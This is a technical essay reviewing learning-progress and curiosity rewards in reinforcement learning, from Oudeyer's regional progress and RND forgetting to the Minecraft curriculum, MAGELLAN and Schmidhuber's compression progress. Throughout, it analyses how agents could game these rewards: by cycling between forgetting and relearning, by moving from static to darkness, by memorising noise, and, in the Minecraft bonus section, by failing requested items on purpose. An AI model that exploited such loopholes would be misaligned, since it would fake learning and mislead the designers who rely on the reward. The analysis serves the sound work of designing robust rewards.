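Hou and colleagues designed their 2025 method, Learning Progress Monitoring, to withstand the noisy-TV problem. The agent's reward is the previous model's error, estimated by an extra network, minus the current model's actual error, both measured as the log of the mean squared error. The extra network trains on a queue of errors that held only 100 entries in the maze experiments and 128 in the Atari games, while the world model trains on a separate replay buffer.

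In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents using the method reached an average of 1,348 across three versions of the maze, 95 more than agents using the next best method. Nearly all of this advantage came from the two versions with noise. Without noise, another method reached slightly more places. In three Atari games, each played with and without noise, the method scored highest in four of the six conditions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it made as much progress in 20 million steps as a standard novelty reward did in 50 million. During that run, the intrinsic reward fell as the agent exhausted the familiar rooms and rose sharply when the agent reached a new region.

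None of these experiments tested whether agents also earn reward by returning to a region they have forgotten. The identity does not settle this question either, because it applies to a reward computed by rerunning the old model on the current data, not to one computed from a prediction of the old error.

Predicting the old error may make the agent lose reward for forgetting when it returns to what it forgot. Suppose the agent has been practising B, where its error is 0.2, and goes back to A, where its error has risen to 1.0. The queue contains only errors from B. If the extra network therefore predicts 0.2 for A as well, the agent loses 0.8 in reward on every step until the next update. After that, the queue contains A's high errors, and the agent earns reward as its error on A falls. If each queue covers exactly one interval between updates, the early losses and later gains cancel over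 the whole phase.

Hou and colleagues did not design the error network for this purpose, and it would not always have this effect. The network might still associate A with the high errors of early training, and the agent would then earn reward as soon as it returned to A. The same mechanism can reward an agent for moving from hard data to easy data. An experiment that sent agents away from a region and back would show which effect is stronger.

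### Curiosity models do forget

The loophole matters only if models forget what agents stop visiting. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) raised the concern that this happens in random network distillation (RND), a common reward for novelty. In RND, a predictor network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network on the observations that the agent visits, and the predictor's error is the agent's reward. The error should shrink as observations become familiar, but the predictor learns mainly from recent observations, so its error on older ones can rise again and make them look new. The paper's remedy was to store old observations and keep training the predictor on them.

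Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, measured the effect in the Atari game *Jamesbond*. Every episode begins with the same image, so the reward for that image should fall during training. With RND, it kept rising. In another test, they recorded moments when the agent was about to die and scored the same frames with predictors from different points in training. The reward was lower after 60 million frames of training than after 20 million, but higher again after 100 million. They suggest that the agent had begun to reach an ocean stage with different scenery and enemies, and that learning about it displaced what the predictor had learned about the earlier stage.

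Hwang and colleagues examined the cause in a small grid world. An agent walked at random through 100 squares, each with its own random observation, and could not step back onto its starting square. When they never reset the agent, the predictor's error on the starting square grew. When they reset it every 200 steps, the error kept falling, because each reset exposed the predictor to that square again. When they made each episode ten steps longer than the last, the error grew again. Episodes also get longer in ordinary training when a more skilful agent survives longer and spends more time away from the start. The agent in the grid moved at random, so it could not have learned to forget in order to earn the reward.

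To test how much forgetting matters, Hwang and colleagues replaced the predictor with visit counts that decayed at a rate they chose. The agent had to find its way through six connected rooms. Without decay, it reached an average score of 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse when the counts lost 0.05% of their value at every iteration, and at 0.1% its score was close to zero.

The proposed remedy, FARCuriosity, divides the predictor's work among many modules. When the current prediction error exceeds ten times its recent average, the system normally stores the current module and starts a new one. When the agent returns to an observation very similar to the one stored with a module, the system reloads that module. It can hold up to 800 modules.

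Hwang and colleagues compared this system with RND on 16 Atari games, training for 100 million frames with three runs per game. The average score rose from 2,946 with RND to 13,073 with this system in *Jamesbond*, and from 2,282 to 9,392 in *Frostbite*. Across all games, the average of the middle half of the scores, measured relative to human performance, rose from 0.68 to 0.91. The same learner reached 0.69 without any curiosity reward, so RND on its own added nothing by this measure.

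The gains came mostly in games with varied scenery, as expected if forgetting was the problem. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the score fell from 210 to zero, and in *Tennis* the system created about 600 modules without improving play. Each game also had only three runs, and in *Freeway* the scores differed by chance alone, 25.1 against 21.3, since the system never created a second module. A new module also starts with high errors, which bring new rewards for exploring, so some of the improvement may come from those rewards rather than from better memory.

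These experiments reward prediction error, so a place becomes more rewarding as soon as the agent forgets it. If the reward were signed progress on the current transition, the agent would earn nothing extra on arriving at a forgotten place and would be rewarded only while relearning it. FARCuriosity's stored modules could reduce that reward too, because a module that still predicts an old region well has little left to relearn there.

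## How progress scores can reward a move to easier data

Forget-and-relearn cycles need a model that forgets. But under two-window scoring, an agent can earn progress rewards even if its model never changes, because moving to easier data also lowers its average error.

Suppose an agent watches random static for one window, with an average error of 1.0, and then spends the next window in a dark room, where its error is 0. Its average error falls by 1.0, so it earns a reward of 1.0, even though its model could already predict darkness and still cannot predict static.

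Signed progress over back-to-back windows adds up to the first window's average error minus the last window's, so the agent can never earn more than the first window's error, which is 1.0 here. But it can still earn more by moving to easier data than by learning. An agent that works on a hard problem until its error falls from 1.0 to 0.4 earns 0.6, while an agent that walks into the dark room earns 1.0. With discounting, the agent does best by finding the easiest data as early as possible and staying there. If it leaves the dark room to explore, it loses reward as soon as its error rises.

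Clipping removes that loss, so an agent that alternates between static and darkness, one window each, earns 1.0 in every second window for as long as it continues. If it switches exactly halfway through each window, every window contains equal amounts of static and darkness, and the agent earns nothing. But if it stays in each place for at least two windows, each stay contains at least one complete window, and every move into darkness earns the full 1.0 wherever the boundaries fall. With 100-step windows and stays of two windows, that is 1.0 every 400 steps. The reward arrives within about two windows of the move that caused it, so an agent should find this loop more easily than one in which a skill must first decay.

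### Comparing errors within a region

Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) described this problem in *The Playground Experiment*, using the example of a robot in front of a television showing static. A robot that seeks falling prediction error would be drawn to opening and closing its eyes, because its view would alternate between unpredictable noise and predictable black. They expected such a robot to get stuck doing this. But with signed progress, the robot would lose as much reward by opening its eyes as it had gained by closing them, so it would do better to keep them shut. Alternating gives a net reward only if something in the system ignores the losses.

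Oudeyer and Kaplan introduced the remedy in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (2004), and Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner gave the fullest account of it in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They considered robots with many activities, such as gripping objects and predicting how someone will react to a sound. Comparing a robot's errors before and after it switches between these two activities has no obvious meaning. They warned that a switch from high error to low error could earn more reward than a real improvement in either skill, so the robot would concentrate on switching.

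Their robot therefore compares its errors only within a region, a set of similar situations. Nobody tells the robot which situations are similar, so it has to build the regions itself:

1. The robot stores every experience as a list of numbers: its sensor readings, the settings of its action and the sensor readings that followed. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences (more than 50 in the 2004 version), the robot cuts it in two. It chooses one sensor or action setting and a cutting value so that the outcomes within each part vary as little as possible. The variance of each part counts in proportion to the number of experiences in it.
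3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's experiences. After every action, the robot adds the squared prediction error to the list for the region it was in.
4. The robot averages about 25 of the latest errors on a region's list and subtracts the result from the same average 15 entries earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress, and it can be negative.
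5. To choose an action, the robot samples some candidates, finds the region each one falls in and usually takes the action whose region has made the most progress lately. Some of the time it acts at random.

Each list contains only errors from visits to its own region, so neighbouring entries may come from times far apart. When the robot closes its eyes, it adds an error near 0 to a list of errors near 0, and its progress is zero. Errors from the static go in a separate list, where they stay high, and progress there is zero on average.

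Oudeyer and colleagues tested the 2007 version on a simulated robot that could drive around a room and emit sounds. A toy in the room moved at random when the sound was in one frequency band, jumped to the robot in a second and stood still in a third. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy after each action. In the first band, prediction was impossible, and in the second it was easy because the distance was always close to zero. In the third, the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds, so the robot could learn to predict it but needed more practice.

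For the first 250 steps, the robot used all three bands equally. It then concentrated on the easy band and later moved to the harder but learnable band, where it eventually spent 85% of its time. It largely avoided the random band. In 100 repetitions, its error on the harder band levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than that of a robot choosing actions at random. The experimenters measured the error on a separate set of examples with learning switched off, so the faster fall came from learning, not from a move to easier cases. They compared the robot with one that acted at random and one that sought high error, but not with one that scored progress without regions, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the regions.

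### What regions leave open

If a region contains both easy and hard cases, an agent can still earn reward there without learning anything. It can visit the hard cases for a while and then the easy ones, which lowers the region's average error. The robot in the experiment could not do this deliberately, because it used one estimate of progress for all the actions in a region and looked only one step ahead. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that designers could combine the same reward with a full reinforcement learning method. Such an agent could learn which actions within a region make the error fall. If progress were signed, the agent would lose reward when it went back to the hard cases. Clipping would remove that loss, so the agent could keep earning reward by repeating the switch indefinitely.

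The cutting rule does not reliably separate easy cases from hard ones. It is based on the variance of outcomes, which a cut reduces only if the two parts have different average outcomes. Suppose half of a region's experiences always have the outcome 0, while the other half have random outcomes with mean 0 and variance v. The variance of the whole region is v/2. A perfect cut leaves one half with variance 0 and the other with variance v, and their average is still v/2, so by this rule there is no benefit in separating the predictable half from the random one. If the random outcomes averaged 2 instead, the variance of the whole region would be v/2 + 1, and the same cut would remove the extra 1. The toy experiment suited the rule because a toy that jumps to the robot is on average closer than one that wanders about.

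Cutting a region can also create false progress for a short time, because both new regions inherit the old list of errors. If half the errors on the list are 1.0 and half are 0, evenly mixed, and the cut separates the situations that produce them, the easy region inherits a list with an average of 0.5, while all its new errors are 0. Its measured progress rises to 0.3 after 15 visits and returns to zero only after 40, when no inherited errors remain in either average. The hard region appears to get worse in the same way.

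Something similar may have happened in the toy experiment. After the first cut, the error fell sharply in the region of easy sounds and rose in the region that held the other two bands. Oudeyer and colleagues say the robot turned to the easy sounds because of that fall, but the inherited errors would have produced part of the fall even without learning. Each cut can have this effect only once, so it affects the order in which the robot explores more than its total reward.

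Measuring progress separately in each region also changes the reward for forgetting. Giving each region its own predictor makes forgetting less likely, which was one of the reasons for doing so. The 2007 paper also mentions a variant with a single shared predictor, which could forget one region while learning another. Suppose the robot leaves a region when its error there is 0.2 and returns when the error has risen to 1.0. The new errors are higher than the earlier errors recorded for that region, so measured progress is negative until the robot begins to relearn. By the time the error has settled at 0.2 again, the negative and positive progress have cancelled out. Signed progress within regions therefore penalizes forgetting, unlike progress measured over a recent window. The penalty applies only when the agent returns, so skills it never revisits can decay without penalty. Clipping negative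 progress to zero removes the penalty but keeps the reward for relearning.

A robot can return to an old activity without having forgotten it. In another experiment in the 2007 paper, a robot dog on a baby's play mat could turn its head, bite and swing a leg at toys. In one run it concentrated on biting the right toy, stopped, and went back to it a little later. Its predictors looked up the most similar stored experience, so it still had the examples from the first period. Random variation in the errors or a newly cut region could have led the robot back to biting.

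### A two-window detector from 2026

Two-window scores without regions are still in use. Trappe (2026), in *Phasor Agents*, builds agents from networks of coupled oscillators, units that each produce a regular rhythm. The agents learn by changing the strength of the connections between oscillators, and a pulse sent to the whole network controls when these changes take effect. One source of pulses is a detector for what the paper calls compression progress. It can use squared error or another loss, so its score need not be in bits. At step t it computes

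Δ = (average error from step t−2L+1 to t−L) − (average error from step t−L+1 to t)

If Δ is above a threshold and enough time has passed since the last pulse, the detector sends a new pulse. The pulse's size is proportional to Δ, up to a maximum. L is typically 50 to 200 steps and the threshold 0.01 to 0.1. A rise in error produces no pulse, so the detector clips progress.

The paper's main safeguard is that the model predicts only external inputs. If the model predicted the network's own activity, the network could lower the prediction error by settling into a very simple rhythm. Trappe also lists three control tests. Pulses should predict later improvement better than pulses with shuffled times do. The same pulses delivered at random times should lead to less learning. The improvement should not come from all the oscillators synchronizing.

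In the reported test, one configuration improved by 87.2%, but the benefit fell sharply when the pulses came at random times. The highest correlation between pulses and later improvement was 0.17. Synchrony ended at 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.95 or more counts as a collapse.

An agent could still trigger the detector by alternating between static and darkness. Both are external inputs, so the safeguard does not exclude them, and a drop from 1.0 to 0 is at least ten times the typical threshold. With windows of 100 steps, an agent whose switches line up with the windows could receive a pulse every 200 steps. The maximum limits the size of each pulse but not the number of pulses.

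None of the three control tests holds the model fixed while the data change. The shuffled pulses show that timing matters for learning, but a pulse can come at a useful time and still result from easier data. The first test might detect steady alternation, because the error rises again whenever the static returns. A more direct test would freeze the model and switch its input from static to darkness, so any pulse would be false. A false pulse would teach the agent to seek darkness only if it strengthened connections that had helped take the agent there.

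### Learning the wrong thing quickly

Same-data scoring doesn't reward an agent for simply moving to easier data, because the agent earns nothing if its model doesn't change. Once the model can fully predict a stream, such as Schmidhuber's example of total darkness, it has no error left to reduce. An agent that has never seen darkness can earn a little while its model learns to predict it, but no more than the model's starting error.

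An agent can still earn reward from noise if its model memorises what it has just seen. In discussing Schmidhuber's 1991 reward, Oudeyer and colleagues point out that comparing the error on a situation just before and just after experiencing it works only for models that learn slowly. A predictor that stores every example might have an error of 1.0 on a frame of static before storing it and 0 afterwards. An agent with this predictor would earn 1.0 for each new frame without getting better at predicting the next one. A network that learns in small steps memorises less of each frame, so the effect is smaller.

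An agent can also learn something real that is of no use to the designer. In Mittal and Gupta's linear construction, the fixed test depends on one coordinate and the agent's data on the other. For example, a model could have two weights, u and w, with a loss of (1−u)² on the fixed test and (1−w)² on the agent's own data. The model starts with u = 0.5 and w = 0. Each training step halves the distance between w and 1 but lowers u by 0.1.

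| Step | Loss on the agent's data | Reward | Loss on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.06 | +0.19 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.02 | +0.05 | 0.64 |

After three steps the agent has earned about 0.98, while the loss on the fixed test has more than doubled. The agent has learned to predict its own data, and the score measures that correctly. The construction assumes that learning one thing damages the other, which need not happen in a real network.

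Mittal and Gupta also measured the gap on their grid puzzles by comparing a model's total progress on its own training stream with its total progress on a sealed test set, while varying a stream bias, k. At k = 0 and k = 0.5, the stream totals were between 29.0 and 30.0 and the test totals between 0.72 and 0.74, a ratio of about 40. At k = 1, progress on the test set was slightly negative. The paper describes the comparison only as "under increasing stream bias" and does not explain how k determines the mix of puzzles.

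The gap at k = 0 is surprising because that setting presumably means no bias, in which case choosing a narrow stream cannot explain the factor of 40. With the experiments' usual cap on the loss, signed progress on any single fixed scoring set cannot total more than about 4.6. If the cap applied here too, most of the 29 to 30 must have come from changes of data, the extra term in the changing-stream identity. New examples keep arriving, and each training step lowers the loss on the examples it uses more than on others. Over the 5,000 training steps the paper normally used, an average gain of 0.006 per step would be enough to reach that total. Some of that gain could come from memorising the latest examples and some from relearning puzzles the model had begun to forget, but the reported totals do not separate the two.

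The result at k = 1 is closer to the problem in the construction, since the model ended slightly worse on the sealed test set. However, the experimenters set the bias themselves, so the experiment shows how far the two scores can diverge but not whether an agent would learn to choose such a stream.

An agent might also produce useless but learnable data itself. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Steve Rayhawk with an example. A short program turns a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. An agent with limited computing power has to store the whole sequence until it reads the seed, and can then replace the sequence with the seed and the program. With a seed of 20 bits, about a million bits shrink to 20 plus the length of the program. This is a lot of compression progress, although most people would find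 it very uninteresting.

The objection does not apply to an agent that can search every possible seed and whose measure of compression ignores running time, because that agent can find the seed itself. Looks notes that compression progress is meant for agents that cannot do such a search in practice. He suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, giving no weight to sequences like this one and some to books or human faces. The designer would then have to decide in advance which data matter.

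## Forgetting cycles observed in a Minecraft curriculum

The forget-and-relearn cycles described so far came from calculations or from a model that experimenters switched between two states by hand. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes an unplanned cycle that appeared while the researchers were training an agent at OpenAI to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools for gathering rarer materials.

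A program requested one of 107 items, and the agent received a reward of 1 if it obtained the item within five minutes. Some items, such as dirt, lie on the surface, while others, such as a diamond shovel, take many mining and crafting steps. At any stage of training the agent could learn only a few items, so random requests wasted most of its attempts. The curriculum instead requested items on which the agent's success rate was changing.

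### How the curriculum measured progress

The simplest estimate of progress on an item compares the current success rate with the rate some interval earlier. Each rate comes from a limited number of attempts, so it is noisy. Over a short interval the noise can be larger than the real change. Over a long interval the noise matters less, but the estimate mixes in old progress and no longer describes the present. Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the expected squared error of the estimate as approximately

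2σ²/(n·Δt²) + ¼·c²·Δt²

where Δt is the interval, n is the number of attempts behind each rate, σ² is the variance of a single attempt, and c is how fast the slope of the success curve is changing. The error is smallest at Δt = (8σ²/(n·c²))^(1/4).

Suppose that each rate comes from 200 attempts and success is near 50%. It is rising by 1 percentage point per 100 steps, but the rise is slowing, and 1,000 steps ago it was 2 points per 100 steps. The two kinds of error, in points per 100 steps, are then roughly:

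| Interval (steps) | Typical error from noise | Error from old progress |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

With the shortest interval, the noise is as large as the progress itself. With the longest, the estimate is double the true value.

In the Minecraft run, the curriculum measured progress as the gap between two running averages of the success rate, instead of between two snapshots. The fast average had a time scale of 1,250 optimizer steps, each of which updated the network after about 17,000 frames of play. The slow average applied the same smoothing to the fast one. One version used clipped progress, which the paper calls unidirectional, and the other used absolute progress, which it calls bidirectional.

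Before calculating the gap between the two averages, the curriculum passed both through a function that magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% counted for 0.19 and a rise from 60% to 70% for 0.02, because the aim was to learn many items rather than perfect a few. The function also makes the score respond sooner to new skills. If success jumped from 0 to 100%, the gap would peak after about 260 steps, compared with 1,250 without the function.

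The same formulas imply a much slower response to forgetting. If success dropped from 100% to 0, the magnified gap would peak only after about 4,000 steps, because the averages would stay high for a long time, and changes at high values get little weight. These figures are new calculations and assume that the agent keeps attempting the item. The gap grows sooner when the agent forgets an item it obtained only occasionally than when it forgets one it had fully mastered.

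The curriculum gave about 90% of its requests to roughly the 20% of items with the highest scores. According to the paper's appendix, the target was 10% of items, and the actual share varied during training.

### The results

Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as discovered if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts. They compared five ways of training:

| Choice of items | Exploration bonus | Items discovered |
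|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 17 |
| Uniform | Fixed | 43 |
| Uniform | Dynamic | About 70 |
| Clipped progress | Dynamic | 79, with repeated collapses |
| Absolute progress | Dynamic | 82 |

The exploration bonus is a small extra reward for collecting target items other than the requested one. The fixed bonus covers every target item, and an agent trained with it often gathered easy items for the bonus when it should have been looking for a hard one. The dynamic bonus therefore covers only items the agent cannot yet obtain reliably.

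Kanitscheider and colleagues ran each training method only once, for 21 days on 32 GPUs. They say that variation between runs was low but give no figures. They call the paper "partial work" and acknowledge that it lacks comparisons with other methods and tests of individual components. The difference between 79 and 82 items therefore means little. The collapses are better evidence because they happened many times within the clipped-progress run, and the number of items fell sharply each time.

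### The surface-and-underground loop

Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the collapses with an example:

1. The agent has learned to obtain underground items. Its success on a surface item, such as a sapling, then happens to improve.
2. The curriculum requests saplings more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface.
3. Being on the surface makes other surface items easier to obtain. Success on those rises too, and the curriculum requests them more.
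4. The agent spends less time underground and begins to forget how to obtain items there. Clipping turns the falling scores into zeros, so the curriculum does not respond.
5. The agent loses almost all of its ability to obtain underground items on request. Only 24 of the 107 items are surface items, so the count drops sharply.
6. After about 1,000 to 2,000 optimizer steps, success on underground items starts to rise again. The curriculum now registers progress there and requests more of them, and the count recovers.

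Another chance improvement on the surface can then restart the loop. The curriculum never completely stopped requesting low-scoring items, which probably gave the agent the few underground attempts it needed to start improving.

The recovery was fast, which Kanitscheider and colleagues take as a sign that much of the skill was still latent in the network.

The agent earned reward for obtaining requested items and from the exploration bonus, while the progress score only determined which item the program requested. The curriculum was a fixed formula with no reward of its own, so it did not learn to cause forgetting. Training drifted into the cycle because the network forgot what it did not practise and the formula did not count falling success. The run with absolute progress supports this explanation, since it differed from the clipped run only in how it treated negative gaps and did not go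 through the same cycles. The sapling example is still an interpretation, because no separate experiment tested whether time on the surface caused the forgetting.

### A bonus that returns when a skill is lost

One of the agent's rewards, the dynamic bonus, depended on its own skill. An item stopped earning the bonus once the agent obtained it in more than 10% of the attempts in which the program requested it, and started earning it again if the rate fell below 10%. Kanitscheider and colleagues intended this to always give the agent a reason to rediscover an item it had forgotten how to obtain.

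The same rule makes a forgotten item pay again. The following is an analysis of that incentive, not an exploit that the paper reports.

At the paper's settings, the first copy of a bonus item in an episode earns 0.25, and each further copy earns half as much as the one before. A separate rule stops the agent from earning the bonus by dropping an item and picking it up again. If the curriculum makes ten requests per episode and chooses items evenly, it requests dirt about 0.09 times per episode, so an agent that always delivers earns about 0.09 per episode from dirt. An agent that nearly always fails when dirt is requested, but picks up one piece in every episode, earns 0.25. This comparison leaves out the time lost on failed requests and on collecting the dirt, but both are small for an item this easy to find. The advantage disappears if the curriculum requests the item more than about once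 every four episodes.

The 10% rule counts only requested attempts, so an agent could earn the bonus without forgetting the skill, by failing on purpose. It could also tell when an item carried a bonus, because the list of bonus items was among its inputs.

The training method gave the agent almost no way to learn this strategy, because it reinforced actions only for reward that followed within the same episode, which lasted at most 9,000 steps. The average that determines whether an item returns changes over about 21 million steps, so training would not credit a failed request with any reward that resulted from it. The incentive would matter for an agent that maximised its reward over all of training.

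### Why absolute progress helped

Under absolute progress, the curriculum requests an item more often when its success rate is changing, whether the rate is rising or falling. When the agent starts to fail more often at underground items, the curriculum requests more of them, so the agent practises those skills before it loses them. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that occasional requests for old items were enough to maintain the skills, which takes far less practice than requesting every learned item all the time.

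Signed progress would not have done this, although it makes cycles unprofitable when used as a reward on a fixed scoring set. A curriculum that favours high signed scores would rank decaying items below unchanging ones, so the decaying items would get even less practice. The two uses have conflicting requirements because a reward should add up to what the agent has gained, while a curriculum should direct practice to wherever it will help.

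Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, compared signed and absolute progress directly. A program called the teacher chose tasks for a network called the student, which learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. The teacher kept a running average of the student's signed progress on each task. Nearly every version of the method did better when the teacher chose tasks by the absolute value of that average instead of its signed value. Matiisen and colleagues call using the absolute value crucial, although each result comes from only three runs.

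Evidence from a simulated walking robot is more mixed. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) introduced a curriculum called ALP-GMM, which varies the height and spacing of obstacles on a track. After each attempt, it finds the most similar earlier track in the robot's whole history and takes the absolute difference between the two rewards. It groups recent tracks into clusters and favours those with large differences. After 20 million steps, the standard robot had mastered an average of 39.6% of the test tracks with ALP-GMM, 33.3% with a rival method that ignored negative progress, and 18.2% with random tracks, over 32 runs each.

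The competing method also measured progress only within a recent window, so ALP-GMM's longer memory may explain the gap as much as the absolute value does. Portelas and colleagues also tested both methods on an artificial learner whose skills could never decay, and the competing method did better overall. This fits the idea that tracking lost skill is useful mainly when the learner forgets.

Other studies used absolute progress without comparing it with clipped progress. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated robot arm to reach, push, lift and stack. In one run, the arm's success at lifting a cube and placing it at a target fell after about 80,000 episodes. The absolute progress score for that skill rose, and the arm practised it more. Because they could not produce forgetting on demand, Colas and colleagues simulated a sensor fault that shifted the perceived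 position of one cube. With the curriculum, the arm regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 when it chose skills at random. A curriculum based on clipped progress might have done almost as well, because clipped progress also counts the rise in success during recovery.

*Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues, 2018) used absolute progress to choose how accurately an arm had to reach a target. The paper states that this avoids catastrophic forgetting, but its experiment compared the curriculum only with choosing the accuracy at random and with always training at the strictest accuracy. Forgetting was also less of a risk than usual, because any movement that meets a strict accuracy requirement also meets the looser ones.

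Noisy measurements produce twice as much false progress under the absolute value as under clipping, because the absolute value counts chance falls as well as chance rises. Fournier and colleagues tested each accuracy level with ten attempts at a time and compared the last three tests with the three before. Under the absolute value, a learner whose true success rate stays at 50% would appear, on average, to have changed by about 10 percentage points. A curriculum with few attempts per measurement can therefore spend a lot of practice on tasks that depend on luck.

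### Absolute progress as a reward

All of these curricula use absolute progress in a simple rule for selecting what to practice. If absolute progress were instead the reward for a system that plans ahead, the system would earn reward for both forgetting and relearning, as in the two-state example.

The teacher of Matiisen and colleagues shows how close the two uses are. The teacher's formal reward is the student's new score on a task minus its score the last time it practised that task. If the scores start at zero, these rewards add up to the sum of the student's latest scores on all the tasks. The reward is signed, so any decay during an absence counts against the teacher when the student returns to the task. Training a teacher to maximise this reward would have required many complete training runs of the student, so Matiisen and colleagues used the selection rule instead. The absolute value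 appears only in that rule.

Suppose someone trained a planning teacher and rewarded it for the absolute value of progress. The student's success on task A falls from 80% to 20% whenever it practises task B, and the same happens to B whenever it practises A. Each time the student returns to either task, the teacher earns 0.6 for the drop in success and 0.6 for the relearning, or 1.2 per visit. A new task on which success climbs from 0 to 80% earns 0.8 once. If learning the new task takes as long as four visits, the teacher earns six times as much in that time by sending the student back and forth between A and B. With signed progress, each visit earns 0, so the teacher does best by choosing the new task.

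A rule that averages absolute changes in performance could get stuck in the same cycle even without planning. If learning either of two tasks makes the agent forget the other, both tasks always show large changes. ALP-GMM chooses 20% of its tracks at random, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

In *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) train an agent to learn a set of skills that a second network, the discriminator, should be able to tell apart. A goal scores highly if pursuing it improves the discriminator on average across all the skills. The score is signed, so an improvement on one skill and an equal loss on another cancel. For future work, they propose testing intrinsic rewards that include absolute progress, so that the agent also attends to goals it is forgetting. If the designer took the absolute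 value for each skill before averaging, a goal that made skills harder to tell apart would score as well as one that separated them. An agent trained to maximise such a score could earn reward by making its skills harder to tell apart and then separating them again.

### Curricula for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models appear to forget during training too. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) compares versions of such agents saved at different points in training. The final version solved 2,808 tasks, while 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three saved versions. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since an agent that solves a task only some of the time can succeed in three versions and fail in the last. But the gap is large enough to suggest that revisiting fading skills in the curriculum could help.

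*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) builds a curriculum of this kind. Its agent practises goals in a text-only world where it picks up objects, grows plants and feeds animals. The world has millions of goals, and measuring success on every one would take too many attempts, so the agent learns to predict its chance of success from the wording of the goal and the starting scene. Progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the current predictor's estimate and an older copy's. The agent can therefore detect progress or forgetting on goals it has not practised recently, if they resemble goals it has.

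In the main experiment, the agent chose among 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible. Over 500,000 practice episodes and eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to reach 90% success in every category. Gaven and colleagues did not compare absolute with clipped progress, so the result is stronger evidence for predicting progress than for using its absolute value. They also warn against generalising from a small language model (248 million parameters) in a controlled world.

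Using a prediction adds another possible source of false progress. The predictor learns only from the most recent episodes, so its estimate for an old goal might drift while the agent's real ability stays the same. The absolute difference would count drift in either direction as progress. This would waste some practice in a curriculum, but an agent rewarded for the difference could earn reward by changing what it predicts about itself.

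Absolute progress remained a standard choice in 2026. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes progress-based curricula as favouring tasks with the largest improvements or deteriorations, and *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses absolute progress as its conventional baseline. Many curricula for training language models measure difficulty instead. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two that order problems from easy to hard, one by success rate and the other by the complexity of the reasoning.

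*Actor-Curator* (2026) discusses a curriculum score called mean absolute advantage, which measures how far the results of several attempts at one problem lie from their average. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the score is 2√(p(1−p)). It depends only on the current success rate, not on how that rate has changed. As the success rate on a skill drops from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 0.8 to 1 and the model practises the skill more. If the success rate falls to zero, the score does too, so a skill that the model has completely forgotten gets no priority.

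## Scoring progress on the agent's whole history

If a recent window makes forgetting free once the old data have left it, one remedy is to let nothing leave. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper does this. It gives the agent the reward

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

where h(≤t+1) is the agent's entire history of observations, actions and rewards, p(t) and p(t+1) are the old and new compressors, and C is the number of bits a compressor needs for that history. Schmidhuber insists that both compressors face the same data. The formula had appeared a year earlier in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007).

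Subtraction is the most obvious way to compare the two numbers, but the 2008 paper allows others. Clipping negative differences to zero would bring back the reward for relearning, however long the history. The paper also gives a version of C that adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit.

### The procedure

Testing a compressor on everything can take many time steps, so Schmidhuber runs two processes side by side. One chooses actions, stores what happens and learns from any reward that arrives. The other repeats a loop:

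1. Keep a copy of the current compressor and note the history so far.
2. Measure how many bits the old compressor needs for that history.
3. Train on the stored history to get what should be a better compressor.
4. Measure how many bits the new compressor needs for the same stored history.
5. Give the agent the difference as its reward, and start again with the new compressor.

Observations that arrive during a round are held for the next one. The loop doesn't check whether the new compressor is better than the old one. If training makes it worse, the reward is negative, but the worse version stays in use.

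Suppose an agent has 1,000 stored observations of a corridor, which its model encodes at 1 bit each. It moves to a garden, and training on the garden damages the model, so the corridor observations now need 3 bits each. The agent loses 2,000 bits of reward in the round when the damage happens, even if it never goes back to the corridor. Scoring by region, as in the robot experiments of Oudeyer and colleagues, would reduce the agent's reward only when it returned. The damage is also less likely when scoring on the whole history, because step 3 trains on the same stored history that the score uses.

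### What the rewards add up to

The total is easy to work out when code length adds up over observations, as log-loss does. Write c(i, t) for the bits that observation i needs under the model from step t, and H(t) for the bits that the first t observations need under that model. At step t, the old model's bill for the history is H(t−1) plus the cost of the newest observation, so

r(t) = H(t−1) + c(t, t−1) − H(t)

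The H terms telescope. If the agent starts with an empty history, the total after T steps is

total reward = Σ c(t, t−1) − Σ c(t, T)

with both sums running from t = 1 to T. The first sum is what each observation cost when it arrived, before the model had trained on it. He and Lin call this the prequential code length. The second is the cost of the whole history under the final model. (If the agent starts with stored data, or if C includes the length of the model itself, the total also contains a starting constant, and the final model's length counts against it.)

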